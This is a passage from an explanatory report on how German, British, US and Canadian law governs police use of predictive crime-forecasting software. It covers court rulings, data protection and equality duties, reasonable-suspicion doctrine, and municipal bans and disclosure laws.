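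| A less serious intrusion, because the law limits the data or methods | To prevent fairly serious crime when there is an identifiable danger, or to protect the most important interests on weaker grounds |
| Analysis that reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or that only identifies dangerous places without generating personal information | It may be enough that police respect the purpose for which they collected the data |

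An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts pointing to a threat, so a general wish to prevent burglary would not justify the first kind of analysis. The third row matters most for patrol maps. A map built only from the dates, types and addresses of burglaries would probably belong there, so German constitutional law, like the AI Act, treats places much more leniently than people. The case for leniency would be weaker if the map drew on files about known offenders, because police would be analysing personal data to produce it.

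The court struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Police had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to explain each use in writing and could not include information from sources such as phone taps or undercover officers.

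The ruling did not slow the spread of such software. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new federal and state laws. It also notes that in almost three dozen earlier cases on the security services' information powers, the court had likewise asked for improvements rather than ruling out a method completely. A legislature can treat the judgment as drafting instructions and pass a broad power again with more detailed limits.

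The civil rights group GFF, which organised the original complaints, argues that several states have done so without meeting the court's requirements. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, its complaint against Hesse's revised law has been pending since June 2024 and one against Bavaria's law since July 2025. GFF also says Bavarian police used their Palantir platform for at least a year with no legal basis. North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear a third complaint, which concerned that state, so police there can go on using Gotham.

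The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Its bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, describes automated data analysis as a central building block. The Bundestag first debated the government's package of digital police powers on 8 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the drafts leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. The AI Act may eventually answer some of them, since German police analysis tools already regularly count as high-risk, according to Pfeffer (2026) in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so German police will have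 the software well before they have to meet them.

The great advantage of Germany's rule over the EU ban is that people have used it successfully. Those whose data might appear in a police search can challenge the law itself without first proving that an officer looked them up. The court accepted that the powers could make prevention more effective because police face growing and increasingly varied streams of data. But it did not test whether the analysis prevents crime, and the court's summary cites no measured effect on crime.

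**British duties.** Britain has no equivalent of the EU ban. Police there have general duties under data protection and equality law, which apply to crime forecasts even though neither law mentions them.

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers personal data that police use to prevent or investigate crime. Police must keep the data accurate. They must also, as far as possible, distinguish facts from opinions, and suspects and offenders from victims and witnesses. A score like Pasco County's, which rose when someone appeared in police reports as a victim, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to distinguish victims from suspects. Police must also assess the risks before processing data in ways that are likely to threaten people's rights.

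Parliament loosened one of the Act's protections in 2025. Police previously needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision about someone by computer alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions more generally, with safeguards such as a right to have a person review them, but keeps tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as race or health. Neither the old rule nor the new one does much about scores that an officer looks at before acting, because a decision with meaningful human involvement does not count as automated.

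The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, can order a police force to change its practices. It did so in 2018, after finding that London's Metropolitan Police had broken data protection law with its Gangs Matrix, a list that rated named people's risk of gang violence. Among other failings, the list did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. The force stopped using it in 2024. People can also ask what data police hold about them, but police can withhold some of it, as John Pegram found in Avon and Somerset.

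Data protection law barely covers a crime map that contains no personal data, but the Equality Act 2010 still applies. Section 149 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's refusal to disclose its training data did not excuse the force.

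By the same reasoning, a British force could not defend a patrol map by saying that the vendor keeps its formula secret. The force would itself have to take reasonable steps to check the map's effect. But the duty concerns how a public body makes its decision, so a force that found a racial disparity, considered it seriously and decided that the pattern of crime justified it could still go ahead. A resident who objected would have to ask a court to review the decision, which requires money and knowing that the map exists.

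Equality law also protects only certain characteristics. In a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) pointed out that software can sort people into new groups that do not match any protected one, and that the result can still be unfair if it deepens social inequality. Poverty is not a protected characteristic under the British Act. If a map sent too many patrols to poor districts, whatever their ethnic mix, much as the Bogotá simulation did to Kennedy, the residents might have no discrimination claim.

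In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned predictive policing. The House of Commons passed the bill without the amendment that June. In its 2026 petition, Liberty is therefore asking for duties that British police do not yet have.

### When a forecast can justify a stop

Even if a forecast and its data are lawful, the Fourth Amendment requires an officer in the United States who is sent to a street because of that forecast to have a reason to stop someone there. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion of crime. This requires less evidence than an arrest, but the officer must be able to point to facts about that person. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself, though it can count alongside other facts, such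 as running away at the sight of police.

In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), written when police had barely begun using the software, Ferguson predicted that courts applying existing law would treat a forecast much like an informant's tip or the label "high-crime area". It would not be enough for reasonable suspicion on its own, but it could be decisive when an officer also saw something suspicious that matched the predicted crime, place and time. His later view, described above, is that the rule ought to bar police from counting a forecast towards suspicion at all.

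**A stop inside a marked area**

Suppose a map marks an area for theft from cars during the evening shift, and an officer there sees a man on the pavement at 11 p.m.

| What the officer sees | May the officer stop him? |
|---|---|
| He walks past with a phone in his hand | No, because being in the box is not enough |
| He looks into three parked cars | Uncertain, and the forecast could decide it |
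| He tries the door handles of three parked cars | Very probably, with or without the forecast |
| He hands another man a small packet | The forecast should not help, because it concerns a different crime |

The forecast makes much difference only in the second row. In the earlier scoring example, the predicted crime had a 1% chance of happening in a marked box during a shift, and a 0.2% chance in a box picked at random. If 200 people walk through each box and one thief is responsible for any crime there, the chance that a particular passer-by is the thief is 1 in 20,000 in the marked box and 1 in 100,000 in the random box, and no court would call either figure reasonable suspicion.

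Suppose looking into three cars is a thousand times as common among thieves as among other passers-by. The man's chance of being a thief then rises to about 5% in the marked box and 1% in the other. Courts have never fixed a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but a judge who accepted these numbers might well allow the stop in the marked box and reject the other.

This is the best case for counting a forecast, and it depends on a hit rate that few departments have measured. If the model ranked the box highly because of past patrols, the true difference between the boxes could be much smaller. The man would also be easier to stop because of the street he was on. Someone who did the same thing in a neighbourhood with less recorded crime would be left alone.

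That second objection persuaded a federal appeals court in *United States v. Curry* (2020). Four officers were patrolling Creighton Court, a public housing complex in Richmond, Virginia, because there had been six shootings and two homicides there in three months. They heard gunshots, drove towards them and arrived about 35 seconds later. Several men were walking away calmly and separately. The officers had no description of a suspect, but they ordered the men to show their hands and waistbands. They struggled with one of the men, Billy Curry, and found a revolver.

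In *United States v. Curry* (2020), prosecutors conceded on appeal that the officers had no individual suspicion of Curry, but argued that the emergency made suspicion unnecessary. The Fourth Circuit rejected that argument by nine votes to six. The majority wrote that police may stop people without suspicion in an emergency only if they target the stops narrowly, with specific information about a known crime and a controlled area. It also refused to give the recent shootings special weight, because that would make the residents of high-crime areas "more susceptible to search and seizure by virtue of where they live".

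The officers were there because of ordinary hot-spot policing, and the judges' account of the night includes no software forecast. The judges still used the case to argue about prediction. J. Harvie Wilkinson, who dissented, credited Richmond's predictive policing for the quick response and called the ruling a "gut-punch" to the method. He feared that police would quietly withdraw from poor neighbourhoods if courts punished them for careful work in an emergency, and he thought cities should be free to try predictive policing.

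Chief Judge Roger Gregory replied that nothing in the ruling stopped police from identifying where crime might occur and sending officers there, and that what mattered was how they treated people when they arrived. Judge Stephanie Thacker called predictive policing "little more than racial profiling writ large". She quoted a 2016 statement by 17 civil rights and technology groups, who held that a computer's judgement can never be a further reason for a stop beyond the facts that produced it. On that view, the officer in the second row of the table could not cite the forecast, only the recent break-ins on that street.

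Several of the judges' claims about evidence are weakly supported. Wilkinson cited a 21% fall in major crime in Richmond from 2005 to 2006, but that figure has no comparison area. He also cited a review of hot-spot patrols that did not test predictive software. Thacker wrote that the Los Angeles programme had led to heavier policing of communities of colour, which the randomized trial there neither confirmed nor ruled out. Judge James Wynn doubted that courts were equipped to weigh such studies and preferred to leave the policy to legislatures.

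Because of the prosecutors' concession, the Fourth Circuit did not have to decide whether a forecast can add to individual suspicion. But its ruling binds federal courts in Virginia, West Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas, and makes it harder to argue there that a red square on a forecast map justifies a stop by itself.

A defendant usually enforces this rule by asking a judge to exclude the evidence, as Curry did successfully. This does not help someone whom police stop, search and release without finding anything. That person can sue, as families in Pasco County did over home visits, but a single short stop is seldom worth the cost of suing. In either case, the judge may never hear of the map, and so would have no reason to ask whether the forecast was accurate.

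### Which software police may buy

A city council can avoid these questions by banning police from buying forecasts. In June 2020, Santa Cruz became the first American city to pass such a ban. *Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026) quotes Justin Cummings, the mayor at the time, as saying that predictive policing and facial recognition could be "disproportionately biased against people of colour".

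The council can approve a system by resolution, as an exception to the ban, if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and its data, that the system safeguards civil rights and that it will not perpetuate bias. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to requiring a test of the forecast itself. The evidence from Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia would make it difficult to find that research supports the technology, and no study covering several years of use has yet supported a finding that a system will not perpetuate bias.

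New Orleans also banned predictive policing in December 2020, Oakland did so in January 2021, and voters in Bellingham, Washington, approved a ban in November 2021. Council bans may not last, because a later council can repeal them. In 2022, amid concern about violent crime, New Orleans changed its ordinance to let police use facial recognition, which it had banned along with predictive policing less than two years before.

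A ban's scope also depends on how it defines the banned technology. If it covers only software that predicts crime, police can still rank streets by last year's burglaries. The definition is harder to apply when forecasting is one feature of a larger police platform.

**Approval and disclosure.** Some cities regulate the purchase of predictive tools without banning it. Pittsburgh has required council approval for predictive policing since 2020. Oakland's broader surveillance ordinance, passed in 2018, requires police to explain what a technology is for, what it costs and how it might affect civil liberties before the council votes. Residents can sue if the city violates the ordinance.

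New York's POST Act of 2020 requires disclosure but not council approval. Police must publish a policy on each surveillance technology and invite comments, and an inspector general audits their compliance. Disclosure would still have helped in the cities where residents told The Markup that they had never heard of PredPol. Neither disclosure laws nor approval laws require police to measure a forecast's hit rate, and a council that approves a system based on the vendor's figures may know little more than the department did.

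**Federal funding.** The federal government has paid for some of the predictive software that local police use, including Chicago's list, but it does not license such software. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden, Representative Yvette Clarke and five other members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that police would not use the grants in discriminatory ways. The department had told them it lacked complete records of which police forces had spent its grants on such systems.

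The lawmakers relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. That argument became much weaker in December 2025, when the Justice Department removed the rules against practices with a discriminatory effect from its Title VI regulations but kept the ban on intentional discrimination. A forecast that leaves out race but sends most patrols to Black neighbourhoods is a typical case of unequal effect without provable intent, so the department could no longer use those rules to withhold a grant over such a forecast.

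Federal agencies face somewhat tighter controls on their own use of AI. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, kept many of the safeguards for "high-impact" AI. It presumes that AI used to forecast crime or assess individuals' risk for law enforcement is high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using them.

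If Border Patrol's teams use a statistical model to flag drivers based on their finances, these rules should cover the model. But the agency's own officials decide whether a system is high-impact, and they can waive the requirements. The memorandum gives drivers no right to sue and does not apply to the local officer who makes the stop.

**Canada.** Canadian police use predictive tools without any formal, transparent government audit of their effects on bias and racial discrimination, according to Butt, a master's student writing in a legal news service in July 2026. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality and protects against unreasonable searches, so a Canadian could challenge a stop or a discriminatory programme in court. Butt argues that traditional legal definitions of discrimination are poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, and that defendants cannot easily challenge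 software whose code and training data are trade secrets. Butt wants Canada to require audits like the one in Los Angeles before its police repeat the same mistakes.
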